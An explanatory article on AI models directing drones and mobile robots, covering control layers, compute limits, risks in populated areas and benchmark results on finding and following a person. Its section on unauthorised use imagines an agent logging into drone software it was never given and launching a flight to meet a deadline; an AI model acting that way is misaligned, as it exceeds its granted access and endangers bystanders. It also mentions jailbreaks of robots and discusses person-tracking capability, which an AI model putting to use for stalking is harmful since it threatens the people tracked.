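# AI control of drones and mobile robots: capabilities, risks in populated areas, and limits on access

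## What counts as physical action by an AI?

AI control of drones and mobile robots is the use of an AI model to direct machines that move through the world, usually carrying a camera and sometimes a load. These machines existed before such models, and engineers wrote their software by hand for one machine and one job. Much robot software is still written that way. In the past few years, researchers have begun to connect robots to the kind of model used in chatbots, so that a robot can act on instructions in ordinary language. When such a machine operates over a street or inside a building, its errors and its owner's intentions affect people who had no say in its use.

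### The machines and the models

A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board that is flown remotely by a person or autonomously by software. European law defines drones very broadly, including radio-controlled model planes and gliders with or without a camera, as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains in *Types of drone the Regulation refers to* (2020). The drones that matter most in towns are small, have several rotors and can hover.

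A mobile robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves through them on wheels, tracks, legs or rotors, so a drone is one kind of mobile robot. In its robotics vocabulary, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021) defines "robot" more strictly than ordinary usage does. Under its definition, a robot must have "a degree of autonomy", and an arm that a person operates entirely by remote control is only a "robotic device".

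An actuator is a part that turns a command into physical motion or release, such as a motor, a gripper or a valve. ISO's definition covers only the parts that move the robot itself, but the latch that releases a drone's parcel matters as much as the rotors to the safety of people below.

A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, is an AI model trained for many tasks and not built for robots. *General-purpose AI models*, published by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, quotes a similar definition from the EU's AI Act, under which the model "displays significant generality" and other companies can build it into many kinds of product. Those products can also act in the physical world, and the definition of an AI system in *Article 3* of the Act includes outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments".

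An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a shell (a program for typing commands to a computer), a web browser, or the software interface of a robot or drone. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science on general-purpose AI, adds that agents do this "with little to no human oversight". When an agent controls a robot or drone, the model outputs text, and several layers of other software convert it into commands for the actuators.

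*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of environment. In a simulated environment, the operator can often reset everything. In a mediated environment, the AI affects the outside world only through people, who interpret its output and decide whether to act on it. In a physical environment, the AI affects the world directly, without a person in between. For example, a chatbot that tells a roofer which tile looks cracked works in a mediated environment, while a model whose output turns a drone's rotors works in a physical one.

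In practice, it can be unclear whether an AI has acted physically. A model might write a flight plan that a tired employee starts without reading, an example of what is usually called automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Formally, the employee made the decision, but they did nothing to determine the drone's route. A model might also write a program that flies the drone later, after the model has stopped running. Models wrote this kind of control software in *Project Pilot*, a test of AI-flown drones that the AI developer Anthropic ran with a company called Andon Labs in summer 2026. For judging risk, it makes sense to count both cases as physical action by an AI, since no human worked out the movement.

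### Remote control, automation and autonomy

Take a drone that inspects the roof of a primary school after a storm.

Under remote control, a pilot stands in the playground, watches the video and decides every turn, including when to back off from a gull. A draft revision of the robotics vocabulary, ISO (2025), calls this teleoperation and includes bomb disposal and surgery among its examples.

In an automated flight over a roof, the operator draws the route beforehand, and the drone flies it and takes a photograph at each marked point. The program does not account for scaffolding that went up that morning. EASA therefore considers it essential that a remote pilot can take over when something happens that the program doesn't cover (*What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?*, 2020).

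With autonomy, the caretaker asks for pictures of any damaged tiles, and the software decides where to start, whether a dark patch deserves a closer look, how to get round the scaffolding, and when the wind is strong enough to come home. The caretaker still chooses the goal, but the machine chooses how to reach it. EASA defines an autonomous drone as one that can fly safely without a pilot and cope with all kinds of unforeseen emergencies. Read strictly, this excludes a drone that hits a chimney because it responded badly to something unexpected. ISO defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks "based on current state and sensing, without human intervention", which a machine can have to a greater or lesser degree. That makes ISO's definition more useful for thinking about accidents.

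Real machines mix these forms. ISO's draft also describes a semi-autonomous mode, in which a pilot steers while software overrides any input that would cause a collision. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose six levels, from no autonomy to full autonomy, adapted from a scale for self-driving cars. At their "intermediate" level, the system does most tasks alone but still depends on a person for critical decisions. They do not treat full autonomy as a goal, because it means that the person in charge has lost control. They would accept it only for a system with contained effects, limited capabilities and robust alignment with human intentions.

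A general-purpose model could describe the photographs to a pilot, draw the fixed route, or run the whole inspection, but autonomy does not depend on such a model. Anthropic points out that there are known algorithms for mapping a building, navigating it, recognising a person and following them. The company set out to test whether a model could do the harder engineering work of choosing suitable algorithms, adapting them to a particular drone and building, and combining them into a working system.

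### Lawful uses

Most of what people want from these machines is ordinary and often good. Rescue teams want to find a missing walker before dark. Farmers use drones to increase crop yields. Inspection, as at the school, keeps someone off a ladder, and ISO lists it as a standard task for professional service robots. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, note that robots already deliver packages and help look after people in elder-care homes. They also expect robots to fill jobs in farming and manufacturing as working-age populations shrink, and they note that robots in disaster rescue may have to work without a trusted network.

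It is harder to say how large these benefits are today. Anthropic reports, from a separate index of job tasks in the United States, that robots can already do three-quarters of physical tasks, mostly in limited settings, but compete with human labour on cost in just 0.3% of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, listed useful robot work such as housework among the things general-purpose AI could not do. The drone tests that summer achieved more than this would suggest, perhaps because a drone can follow a person using a camera and rotors, without having to handle objects.

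The same skill often has both useful and harmful applications, which complicates policy. Software that finds a lost child from a photograph can also find a woman who has moved house to get away from someone. Anthropic makes this point about its own test, which measured the ability to locate and follow a person. Search and rescue needs that ability, but an overreaching authority or an unaccountable private individual can abuse it.

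### Misuse, over-delegation and unauthorised use

An AI-directed machine can cause harm in three ways, and a measure that stops one may have no effect on the others.

Misuse occurs when a person uses AI to direct machines at someone. If a man tells an AI agent to have a drone follow his former partner home, he is as responsible as if he had flown the drone by hand. It is fair to ask whether the model's developer or the drone's maker should have made this harder, but the answer does not reduce his responsibility. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but Perlo and colleagues point to research showing that commercially available robots inherit their language models' vulnerability to jailbreaking, in which a user writes prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

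Over-delegation occurs when an organisation lawfully hands too much to AI and people are hurt or watched by mistake. For example, a property company might let software run its roof inspections across a city without anyone checking the footage, and for months the drones record families through their skylights. The company is primarily responsible because it chose to delegate and could have kept a person in charge. European drone rules similarly require each flight to have a remote pilot who assumes responsibility for it, according to Perlo and colleagues. Blame is then shared among the manufacturer, the firm that updates the software, the operator and the owner, because they all shaped what the machine did. Perlo and colleagues argue that charging only the person who keeps the machine overlooks the others.

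Anthropic expects the pressure to over-delegate to grow as models improve. It draws an analogy with programming, where people at first approved nearly every step a coding agent took but within months trusted agents to work alone for long stretches. Once a model performs as well as a competent team, people start to see a human supervisor as a cost. Anthropic sells coding agents, and its analogy is imperfect because a bad drone flight may injure someone, whereas a programmer can usually throw away bad code. That difference could keep supervisors in place for longer. Still, the analogy plausibly explains how a careful organisation ends up with careless practices without anyone making an obviously bad decision.

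Unauthorised use means that an AI uses machines without anyone's permission. Suppose an agent has to finish an inspection report by Friday and one photograph is missing. The agent logs in to drone software that nobody gave it access to and launches a flight. No person chose this act, and an AI cannot pay damages. The EU AI Act's definition of a provider, for instance, covers people, companies and public bodies. Responsibility therefore has to fall on some combination of the developer that trained the agent, the organisation that deployed it and whoever left the drone accessible to it. Nobody has settled how to divide it. Although the flight is unauthorised, somebody can end it by closing the agent's account. That makes it much milder than what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a loss of control scenario, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path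 to regaining control".

Two questions help distinguish the cases: did a person mean harm, and had anyone authorised the AI to use the machine? If a stranger tricks a delivery robot into ramming a cyclist, that is misuse, even if the robot is highly autonomous. A security robot that follows the wrong person home during its normal duties may look strange from outside, but this is a case of over-delegation.

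### What physical reach changes

Perlo and colleagues sort the risks of "embodied AI", meaning AI systems that perceive and act in the physical world, into four categories.

| Category | Risks that Perlo and colleagues list | What a physical machine adds |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Deliberate harm; accidental harm | The machine itself can hit or cut someone |
| Informational | Privacy violations; misinformation | Cameras and microphones that move about |
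| Economic | Lost jobs; inequality; concentration of power | Effects on manual as well as office work |
| Social | Bias; unclear liability; lack of transparency and trust; unhealthy attachment; wider changes to society | A biased or mistaken judgement can injure someone at once |

The list mixes harms that already occur with ones that Perlo and colleagues only project. They also acknowledge that "embodied AI" is partly a marketing term for a development of ordinary robotics, where researchers have studied safety for decades. For people who live where drones fly, the physical and informational risks are the pressing ones.

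The clearest change is that an AI controlling a robot can injure someone directly. Software alone can contribute to an injury, for example through a wrong dose in a medical record, but a nurse has to act on the record first. With a robot, small failures of common sense also become accidents. *Embodied AI* gives the example of a humanoid robot that sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table.

Observation by a drone also raises a consent problem, because the people under it have not agreed to be observed. People can decline to use an app, and they can learn where a fixed security camera is. Perlo and colleagues ask how anyone could opt out of being recorded by a machine that moves through public space, or even find out who holds the recording.

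Physical action can also cause harm that nobody can undo. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define a physical environment partly as one where changes persist and no one can simply reset them. The difference from software is one of degree, since nobody can undo the leak of a diary either. Still, a deleted file can be restored from a backup, and there is no equivalent remedy for a broken leg.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel turn these ideas into a rough scale of an AI agent's power over its environment, from E.0 to E.5. An agent with only limited effects in the physical world scores E.3, the same as an agent with considerably larger effects that works through people. A system that only observes scores E.0 in every environment, because the scale measures the power to cause change. They offer the scale as a first heuristic that needs refinement, but they also treat it as a guide to risk, and it understates the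 risk of surveillance. For example, a drone that films someone in their bedroom may seriously harm that person without changing anything in the room.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, use the term "embodiment gain" for the capabilities that a model acquires when someone connects it to sensors and actuators. The connection does not change the model itself, which still makes the same kinds of mistakes and can be tricked in the same ways, but a false statement that would have misled a reader may now send a machine the wrong way. A developer that tests only the model on its own before release may therefore miss part of the risk. Goemans and colleagues present this limit of testing as one that may emerge in the coming years, and they do not measure it.

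Physical machines also face constraints that software does not. A program can spread to thousands of computers in minutes, but someone has to buy each drone, charge it and get it to the right place. Models that perform well in simulation often do worse in the real world, a problem roboticists call the reality gap. Denying AI access to robots would not entirely prevent it from affecting the physical world, because a model can still get a person to act for it.

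## How does an AI model control a drone or robot?

A language model controls a drone's rotors through a stack of programs, each of which turns a coarse instruction into finer ones for the program below it. Most of these programs are older than language models. Ordinary control software flies the drone for nearly all of each second, even when a chatbot is giving the instructions.

### The layers, from the motors up

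The lowest layer on a drone is the flight controller, the onboard computer and software that keep the drone stable and carry out movement commands. A drone with several rotors tips over without constant correction. The flight controller reads tilt and rotation from its sensors, compares them with what the current command requires, and speeds up or slows down each motor to correct any difference. It repeats this many times a second, whether or not a new command has arrived. Burke (2025), in *Robot builds a robot's brain*, compares this layer to a person's breathing and reflexes. Motor control does the same job on a wheeled robot, where less is at stake because the robot can stop if it loses its instructions.

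A layer of perception and navigation software above the flight controller estimates where the machine is, what is around it and which way is clear. This is harder in the air than on the ground. *Vision-Language Navigation for Aerial Robots* (Xia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that a wheeled robot moves in three ways (forwards, sideways and turning), while a drone moves in six (along three axes and around each of them). A street robot's camera also stays at about the same height, whereas a drone's view of a chimney changes drastically as the drone climbs or tilts. The software can estimate the drone's position and speed fairly well, but it has information only about the surroundings its sensors have covered.

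The mission planning layer holds the list of places to go and things to do there, such as the route over the school roof, which a person usually draws on a map at a control station. Some decisions at this level are difficult. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (Michelson, Muric and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone on a search-and-rescue flight near an airport, with a crosswind that strengthens with height, poor satellite positioning and a 30% battery reserve. The drone could climb, descend, go home or change its search pattern. Choosing well takes judgement about the mission but no knowledge of the motors. According to the answer key, the drone should drop to 60 metres and adjust the spacing of its search lines.

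A general-purpose model, if there is one, sits above the traditional software. Xia and colleagues point out that this software works well when given exact waypoints but cannot turn a sentence into a series of actions that fit what the camera shows. The model can turn a request such as "see if the storm damaged any tiles" into the list of steps that a person would otherwise have drawn up.

The layers run at very different speeds. Cladera, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments*, give figures for a wheeled robot they built at the University of Pennsylvania. It updated its map of obstacles well over ten times a second and looked for objects about five times a second. A model that describes images in words ran about once a second. During a 35-minute mission, the robot called its general-purpose planning model 41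 times, or about once every 50 seconds.

Engineers draw the boundaries between layers in different places. Burke, for instance, puts collision avoidance above the control station. Judging the risk depends on knowing which layer a general-purpose model works in and whether it works there before or during the flight.

### Writing the control software before the flight

Burke, an engineer at the University of California, Irvine, had AI models write all the code for a drone control station, the software that shows a drone on a map and sends it commands such as "take off" or "fly to this point". When something broke, he pasted the error message into the model and asked for a fix. The finished program had about 10,000 lines, ran on a small computer on the drone, and let a pilot fly the drone from a web browser.

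The work took about 100 hours, much of it spent waiting for the models to respond. Burke estimates that his students spent about 2,000 hours on a very similar system, so the AI version was about 20 times faster to build. The comparison is rough, because he worked out the students' hours from course credits and already knew from their project what a good control station should do. The students' system could also handle logins and store data for groups of drones, which the new one could not.

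A person still commanded every flight in this project by pressing buttons on the web page, and the AI did not write the flight controller. In summer 2025, Burke thought models could not yet write one, because a common flight controller has about a million lines of code. Models have improved quickly since then. The robotics website Understanding Robots reports that by July 2026 Anthropic's Claude could write a program that walked a four-legged robot slowly through a maze. That summer, Anthropic's Drone-Bench tested whether models could write software to find and follow a person.

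When a model writes software in advance, the model's slowness no longer matters. The finished program runs as fast as any other and needs no connection to the model. However, like a route drawn beforehand, it cannot deal with anything its code does not cover.

The finished program also lacks the model's safeguards. A model may refuse to write software for following a named woman, but once it has written general software for following people, it cannot control whom the drone follows.

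Nobody had read Burke's code line by line either, and he calls it dangerous to fly a drone on such code. Some early flights had minor problems. The drone's position on the map once did not update, and the drone once did not take off when told to. He flew only over a large empty field, set a strict geofence, and kept a separate radio at hand for flying the drone manually. He says it is unclear how to test such software before flying it over people.

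### Giving instructions to other software

A model can instead work during the mission and leave the movement to other programs. Google researchers showed an early version of this in April 2022 with a system called SayCan. When asked to clean up a spill, the language model could work out that the robot should get a rag and then go to the spill. It could not move the robot's arm, so the researchers gave the robot a fixed set of skills. According to Michelson and colleagues, the language model scored each skill on whether it would help with the task, and a separate program scored it on whether the robot could do it at that moment. For example, "pick up the rag" would help with a spill but should score badly when no rag is within reach.

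Cladera and colleagues used this approach outdoors with a drone and a wheeled robot. An operator typed a request such as "I heard of construction around the eastern roads. Can you check?" The general-purpose model, GPT-4o, listed things to look for, such as cranes, scaffolding and hard hats, and sent the list to the drone. The drone photographed the area, marked roads and objects on a simple map, and sent the map to the wheeled robot. The model then chose places for the wheeled robot to visit, and conventional software drove it there.

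In these tests, the drone flew a route that the researchers had set beforehand to keep it away from unsafe areas, and the model only influenced what the drone looked for. Other descriptions of a language model that "controlled a drone" in an experiment could mean this or actual piloting, so it helps to check which one the model did.

The team tried seven different requests. In five of them, the wheeled robot worked alone with a rough map from satellite images, and it succeeded in 9 of 11 runs. Both failures happened on the longest mission, which was about 1.2 kilometres. In one, windblown leaves disrupted the robot's laser scanner, and the robot lost track of its position. In the other, the robot lost its radio link to the language model that was making the plans. The remaining two requests also used the drone, over routes of about 700 metres.

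In a separate comparison, the robot had to find and report on a staged chemical spill. It succeeded in five of six runs with the drone's help and in none of three without any map. There were few runs, but the results suggest that the view from above helped substantially and that the language model was bad at exploring unknown ground.

The weakness of this approach is that a model's plan may not match the world. Language models sometimes invent facts, such as a road that does not exist, so the researchers had another program check that each plan was possible according to the map. This check could not catch errors in the map itself. The drone sometimes marked a building as a road, and a plan to drive through that building would pass. An independent safety filter would need its own information about what is in front of the robot. This system usually detected the mistake only when the driving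 software could not find a way through and gave up. The planner then deleted the false road from the map.

Some US defence officials want generative AI only to translate commands and not to control how drones behave, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*.

### Specifying the movements directly

In the most direct method, the model outputs the movements themselves. In 2023, Google researchers took a language model that could process images and trained it further on 130,000 demonstrations of robots doing tasks. This produced RT-2, the first vision-language-action model. RT-2 took in a camera image and an instruction and output numbers for the position and rotation of the robot's gripper. According to *Understanding Robots*, the largest version needed four AI chips outside the robot and could give only one to three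 commands a second.

Later models of this type are smaller and faster. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, has 3.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 55 billion for the largest RT-2. It takes 73 milliseconds to produce one second of movement, so the robot can keep moving while the model computes the next second. But the smaller models can handle a narrower range of situations. They are good at movements like those in their training data but may fail at long tasks or in unfamiliar settings.

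Until recently, general-purpose models were very poor at controlling robots. In Anthropic's tests in July 2026, the best of them succeeded at 5.5% of tasks on a common benchmark for robot arms, compared with 86% for a specialised model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Robocurve, an independent group that tests robots, had Astra put a block into a bowl by specifying the arm's positions, and it succeeded 95% of the time. Claude Fable 5 had succeeded 5% of the time. Astra also briefly ranked above the specialised models on another robotics benchmark. An OpenAI employee had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap arm, but demonstrations like this show what a model can do when it succeeds and give little indication of how often it fails.

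Astra still stops for seconds at a time to work out its next movement, and it is far too large to run on a robot. General-purpose models can be much slower than specialised ones. Robocurve gave Claude Opus 5, another general-purpose model, a block and a bowl covered by a piece of paper. It took seven minutes to solve the problem, while a specialised model took seven seconds.

Researchers disagree about whether one large model could eventually handle both the reasoning and the movement. Chong Zhang, a PhD student at ETH Zurich, told Understanding Robots that it plausibly could. Zeyu Shen, at Princeton, doubts it, because Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and a robot would still need a small local model in case its connection failed. Shen's view seems stronger for machines that move among people. Speed may improve quickly, but a robot that depends on a distant computer for every movement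 will always have trouble when the connection drops.

None of this evidence about Astra comes from drones. An arm fixed to a table can pause for any length of time between movements. In some research systems, a model chooses a drone's movements. Xia and colleagues report that most of these systems pick from a short list such as "forward", "left" or "up", each for a fixed distance. This suits a model that produces text, but it makes flight jerky and imprecise. Other systems output a speed or a target point, and the flight controller, the lowest layer, still carries it out. The standard of success can also be loose. One well-known benchmark counts a flight as successful if the drone stops within 20 metres of its goal, which in a town could put it at the house next door.

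### Why slow models plan and fast software flies

If a drone flies at 5 metres per second, about the speed of a relaxed cyclist, and the model directing it takes 3 seconds to make each decision, the drone travels 15 metres between decisions. It could hit a tree, a cable or a person in that distance. A program on the drone that checks its surroundings 50 times a second leaves much less room for a collision, because the drone moves only 10 centimetres between checks.

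The same calculation applies to the systems described above. Some of them ran on robot arms or wheeled robots rather than drones, so the distances only give a sense of scale.

| Process | Time per decision | Distance covered at 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Local control loop, 50 times a second | 0.02 s | 10 cm |
| Object detection on the wheeled robot of Cladera and colleagues | about 0.2 s | about 1 m |
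| Largest version of RT-2, according to Understanding Robots | 0.3 to 1 s | 1.7 to 5 m |
| General-purpose model with a 3-second pause | 3 s | 15 m |
| Object detection on the drone of Cladera and colleagues | 3 to 5 s | 15 to 25 m |
| Small language models on a drone-sized computer, tested by Michelson and colleagues | about 4 to 17 s | about 20 to 85 m |

Over those 15 metres, the flight controller keeps the drone level, and obstacle-avoidance software, if the drone has it, can still stop it short of a wall. But the model makes no new decision about whether the drone should be going that way. Engineers therefore give the slow model questions that can wait, such as which side of the roof to inspect next, and leave everything urgent to fast software.

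Flying more slowly helps compensate for the model's delay, and a drone with several rotors can hover while it waits, though a fixed-wing drone cannot. Hovering drains the battery, and people keep moving in the meantime. After a 3-second pause, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second will be 4.5 metres from where the model's last picture showed them. To follow someone, a slow model has to pick the person out once and hand the job to faster tracking software, which will follow the wrong person if the model picks the wrong one.

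### Computing on the vehicle or somewhere else

The general-purpose model can run on the drone (onboard computing) or on another machine that the drone reaches over a communications link (offboard computing). That machine might be a server in a distant data centre or a laptop in the operator's van.

A drone's onboard computer must be light enough for the drone to lift and use no more power than it can supply. *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs* (2026) reports that a drone about 50 centimetres across uses 100 watts or more in total and can carry something like a desktop computer, while a 10-centimetre drone uses about 5 watts in total and carries a simple microcontroller. The paper also describes a tiny model that runs 200 times a second on such a chip by performing only a few thousand calculations per image, for one narrow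 job.

Chips made for vehicles do far fewer calculations than those in data centres, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explained some years ago, and they have less working memory. On the drone in the Pennsylvania tests, the image software filled 12 gigabytes of memory, and when it had to find small objects, the researchers sometimes had to switch to a smaller program that located them less accurately. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, estimates that the best object detectors that can run on small devices are generally about 30% less accurate than their laboratory versions.

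Even a model small enough for a drone's computer may not work on it. Michelson and colleagues tested small models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions about drone missions, each with seven possible answers. The best one got 77.65% right on a desktop computer, close to the 80% or so of some much larger models. Always answering "C" would have scored 25%. The best model was one of four designed to choose between options instead of writing text. On a drone-sized computer, the other three never answered a question because of problems in converting or running them. The best one ran, but gave different probabilities from the original. Ordinary language models ran properly, but some of their answers changed between the two computers even though the model file was identical. Results from a desktop test may therefore not exactly match how a model behaves on a drone.

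Offboard computing avoids most of these limits, since the drone only needs a camera and a radio. But CSET's *Onboard AI Constraints and Limitations* lists speed, reliability, security and privacy among the things that can suffer when a remote computer does the processing. Better networks will solve only part of this. *Computing on the Fly* (2026), a workshop report on civilian drones, mentions research into mobile networks with delays of under a millisecond, but the drone would still have to wait for the remote model to run, which might take 3 seconds.

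*General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a 2026 study by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, finds that general-purpose models still lack both the ability and the speed to match human drone operators. Small, narrow models respond quickly but cannot handle many complex decisions. The most capable models need too much memory to fit on drones, and the chips that could run them are heavy, expensive and use a lot of power. GovAI therefore expects sophisticated autonomy to appear first on a few large drones and on drones that connect to computers elsewhere.

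It estimates that systems as capable as today's best AI will not fit on most drones for at least one to three years. This assumes that the limits on drone hardware stay roughly as they are, and that developers keep shrinking models at the current rate without losing performance. The wait would be longer if that progress slowed, and shorter if drones could carry much better chips. The estimate covers only whether a model would physically fit. A drone might carry a model as capable as today's best and still fly badly because the model was too slow or had not been trained for the task. By the time such a model fits, the best models in data centres will presumably have improved further.

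GovAI wrote about war, where an enemy will try to jam the link between a drone and a distant computer. Jamming is unusual over a suburb, so a civilian with good mobile coverage can already connect a drone to the largest models and tolerate the pauses. The one to three years should not reassure people who worry about misuse in towns. When a drone relies on a model running on a company's servers, the company can refuse a request or close an account, but it can't do so if someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on the drone.

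### One central planner or many local decisions

A system with several vehicles also needs a choice about where the planning happens. For example, six drones might be searching a large park for a missing child.

Under a central planner, one computer holds the map, gives each of six drones a strip to search, and sends them all to the same corner when one spots a red coat. This makes good use of the drones, but the planner needs regular reports from every one. If a drone loses its connection, the planner cannot determine whether it has searched its strip. A person can easily intervene, because they can watch one screen and reject the plan or order all the drones home. However, a single mistake or intruder can misdirect all six drones.

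If the drones decide locally, each one chooses nearby ground that hasn't been searched and shares data with the others when they are in range, so the search continues through gaps in the signal. The messages can also be small. After a kilometre of flight, the map that Cladera and colleagues' drone shared took up 12 to 17 kilobytes, much less than a typical photograph. But an operator can only redirect the drones they can contact, and has to rely on rules set before take-off for the rest, such as a boundary and a return time.

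Cladera and colleagues describe several ways for the vehicles to communicate. Constant contact is best when an operator has to stay involved, but it keeps the vehicles within radio range. Vehicles can also agree to meet at intervals and exchange information. The Pennsylvania team had its vehicles communicate whenever they could. The drone flew to the wheeled robot's last known position, searched for it, and handed over the map. A stop order sent this way could take minutes to arrive. The language model still needed a continuous link to OpenAI's servers, so the team put out extra radios to carry its messages.

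Mixed designs are common. Jacobs's *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* describes one company's military test, in which a large model planned the mission and smaller models on each vehicle carried it out. Waymo's cars drive themselves, and remote staff tell them how to get past situations they cannot resolve. Swarms, which are groups of drones that coordinate with one another, are less advanced than the word suggests. Steckler, a scholar at GovAI and a former army aviation officer, finds that swarming in Ukraine remains immature and still operates under at least one pilot.

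A person can intervene at different layers as well as in different places. In the Pennsylvania tests, the operator typed new instructions to the planner, and someone also took over the driving when the robot met a bus, a puddle or a kerb it had not detected. Burke's spare radio also operated at the lower level. It bypassed the AI-written software, so it would still have worked if that software had crashed. Taking over the controls is a more dependable safeguard than instructing the planner, but one person can fly only one drone at a time.

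Giving instructions is less work, but it still takes frequent attention. On the construction mission, the operator sent the wheeled robot 21 updates in 35 minutes, or one every 100 seconds. If ten robots needed the same attention, one person would have to send an instruction every 10 seconds, with hardly any time to look at what each robot had found before deciding where to send it next.

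## How well can current models find and follow a person with a drone?

Inside an office, the best current models can write software that picks a chosen person out of a drone's video and follows them at low speed, at least as well as a team of AI engineers with coding agents can. Getting the drone into the right room first has been harder, and until September 2026 every model in the main test fell short at mapping the building. The evidence on outdoor search is weaker because it comes from simulations with older or more specialised models.

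### The robot dog tests

Before it tried drones, Anthropic tested whether Claude could help people program robot dogs. *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a one-day contest in August 2025 in which eight of the company's researchers tried to make the robots fetch beach balls. None of them was a robotics expert, though a couple had entered Lego robot competitions at school. Anthropic randomly assigned four to work with Claude and four to work without it, and gave each team its own robot. The teams first steered the robots with the manufacturer's controls. They then had to connect their own computers to the robots and write a steering program, and finally write a program that would find and fetch the ball with nobody steering.

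The team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks and the other team finished six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude believed a false claim on the internet, dismissed the easiest way to connect, and struggled until the organisers gave it a hint. Without the hint, the gap would probably have been wider. However, the team without Claude wrote its steering program faster and worked out how to track the robot's position sooner. The team with Claude tried several approaches at once and wrote about nine times as much code, some of which was a distraction.

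The Claude team also nearly caused an accident through human error. They told their robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. The robot carried out the command until an organiser grabbed it and switched it off.

Two teams on one day make a very small sample. All the participants used Claude every day at work, so losing it may have slowed one team more than it would slow people who had never relied on it. Anthropic expects a narrower gap among people less familiar with AI.

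At that time, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the job alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. Less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7 could. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), a report on the second phase, describes three trials in which a researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt, approved the model's commands and told it when to start the next task. The model took 9 minutes 35 seconds on the four tasks that both teams had completed. The team with Claude had needed 181 minutes, and the team without it 361 minutes. Opus 4.7 also wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude. Both teams were beginners, however, and an experienced roboticist would have been much faster than either.

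Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. It could get the robot behind the ball, but then knocked the ball about with little control. People using the handheld controls had fetched the ball after some practice, because they could see it drifting and correct for it. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the robot was capable of the task. Ilie and colleagues think current versions of Claude could very likely do the same with more time and more supporting software.

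In the drone tests that summer, models were good at following a walking person, even though they had been bad at other tasks that take constant small corrections.

### Project Pilot and Drone-Bench

In Project Pilot, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, asked models to make a four-rotor drone find a particular person in an office from a photograph and then follow them. Andon Labs turned this task into a benchmark, Drone-Bench. Anthropic says that Andon Labs ran the evaluations and did not give it access to the benchmark. This makes it harder for Anthropic to tune its models to the test, deliberately or by accident.

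In Drone-Bench, the model writes the software that flies the drone rather than flying it directly. Andon Labs had also tried letting models choose every movement, such as going forward three metres or turning by some angle. In the forum thread that announced the benchmark, *should we be worried about how good ai is getting at coding*, it reported that the drone moved far too slowly to follow anyone and that the models were "really bad" at choosing the movements. Drone-Bench therefore measures how well models program drones, and a model that scores well could still be very bad at piloting one.

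Andon Labs split the job into five sub-tasks and simulated each one so that it could run every model many times. Its staff, who are experts in AI but not full-time roboticists, used coding agents to help write baseline software for each sub-task. When they combined these programs, the drone found and followed a person in the real office. A model passes a sub-task if its own software does at least as well as the baseline. People without AI help might not reach this baseline, but specialists with more time could presumably beat it, so passing does not mean that a model has outperformed the best humans.

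Andon Labs tested 15 models from three developers, ranging from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Newer models generally got further on every sub-task. Fable 5 did best overall, and Andon Labs then tried that model's software on the real drone.

| Sub-task | What the software has to do | Best simulated result by mid-2026 | Fable 5's software on the real drone |
|---|---|---|---|
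| Reconstruct | Turn video of the office into a 3D model and a map of obstacles | About 47% of the baseline | Map errors, including a doorway where there was a wall |
| Localize | Work out where the drone is on the map from what its camera sees | Reached the baseline | Suffered from the errors in the map |
| Navigate | Plan a route between rooms and fly it | Reached the baseline | Could not get from room to room |
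| Detect | Find the right person in the video, given a photograph of their face | Reached the baseline | Noticeably better than the baseline |
| Follow | Keep the person in view at a steady distance | Reached the baseline | Noticeably better than the baseline |

In the real flight, the software headed for what it had identified as a doorway and flew the drone into a wall. Fable 5 had passed the navigation sub-task in simulation, but in the office its navigation software had to use Fable 5's own faulty map. Scores on separate sub-tasks can therefore overstate how well the whole system will work, because one weak part can make the others fail.

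Anthropic instead called mapping the missing piece and predicted that the whole task would suddenly become feasible once a model could map. To outsiders, this would look like a leap in ability, although most of the progress had happened gradually on the other sub-tasks.

A commenter in the forum thread questioned whether mapping should be a separate step. To find someone in a room, they wrote, they would walk in, look around and steer past obstacles, forming a picture of the place as they went. Andon Labs replied that the alternative was to let the model choose each movement, which had not worked. The reply does not address another option, in which the model writes software that explores and maps at the same time. If such software worked well, the low mapping scores would understate how close models were to success.

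Press coverage could give the impression that the models had already succeeded on their own. OODA Loop's *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person* quotes a news report in which a drone "stalks its human target around the house", passing through doorways and avoiding lamps. The report describes the software as "built with" widely available AI models. That description fits the baseline software, which people made with coding agents, better than Fable 5's own software, which couldn't get through a doorway. What a person can build with AI help matters to anyone worried about a hostile neighbour. Fable 5's solo result matters more for judging how much skill that neighbour would need.

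### One good run out of ten

In Andon Labs' tests, models reached the baseline at least once in ten simulated runs on four of the five sub-tasks, but Fable 5's average performance reached it on only three. Anthropic estimates that average performance trails the best performance by about six months. Fable 5's average run in summer 2026 was roughly as good as the best run of any model at the start of the year.

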